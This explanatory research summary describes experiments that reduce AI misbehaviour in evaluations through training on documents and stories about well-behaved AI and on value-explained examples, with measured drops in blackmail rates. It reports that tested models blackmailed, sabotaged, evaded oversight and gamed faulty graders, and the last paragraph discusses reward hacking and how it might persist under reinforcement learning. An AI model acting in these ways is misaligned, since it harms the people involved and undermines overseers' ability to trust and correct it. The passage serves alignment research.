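
The researchers trained models to predict invented documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, along with stories about AI systems that behave well. This lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories did not describe blackmail or situations like those in the tests, so the models had not simply memorised the right responses.

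Examples of good behaviour helped most when they included reasons. Fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples of the model resisting temptations much like those in the tests only lowered the average rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the choice in terms of the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%. It fell to about 1% with a much smaller set, in which the model advised people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight. Getting the same result with examples like the tests took 28 times as much text.

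However, a model that has learned to avoid blackmail and sabotage may still exploit a faulty test, because gaming a grader is a different behavior. Hu and colleagues came closer to testing this by training models on documents about Claude following its users' intentions, but their largest model gamed its tasks only slightly less often as a result. To find out whether the effect of such documents lasts when gaming is rewarded, researchers could train models with and without them, then put both through reinforcement learning on the same exploitable tasks.
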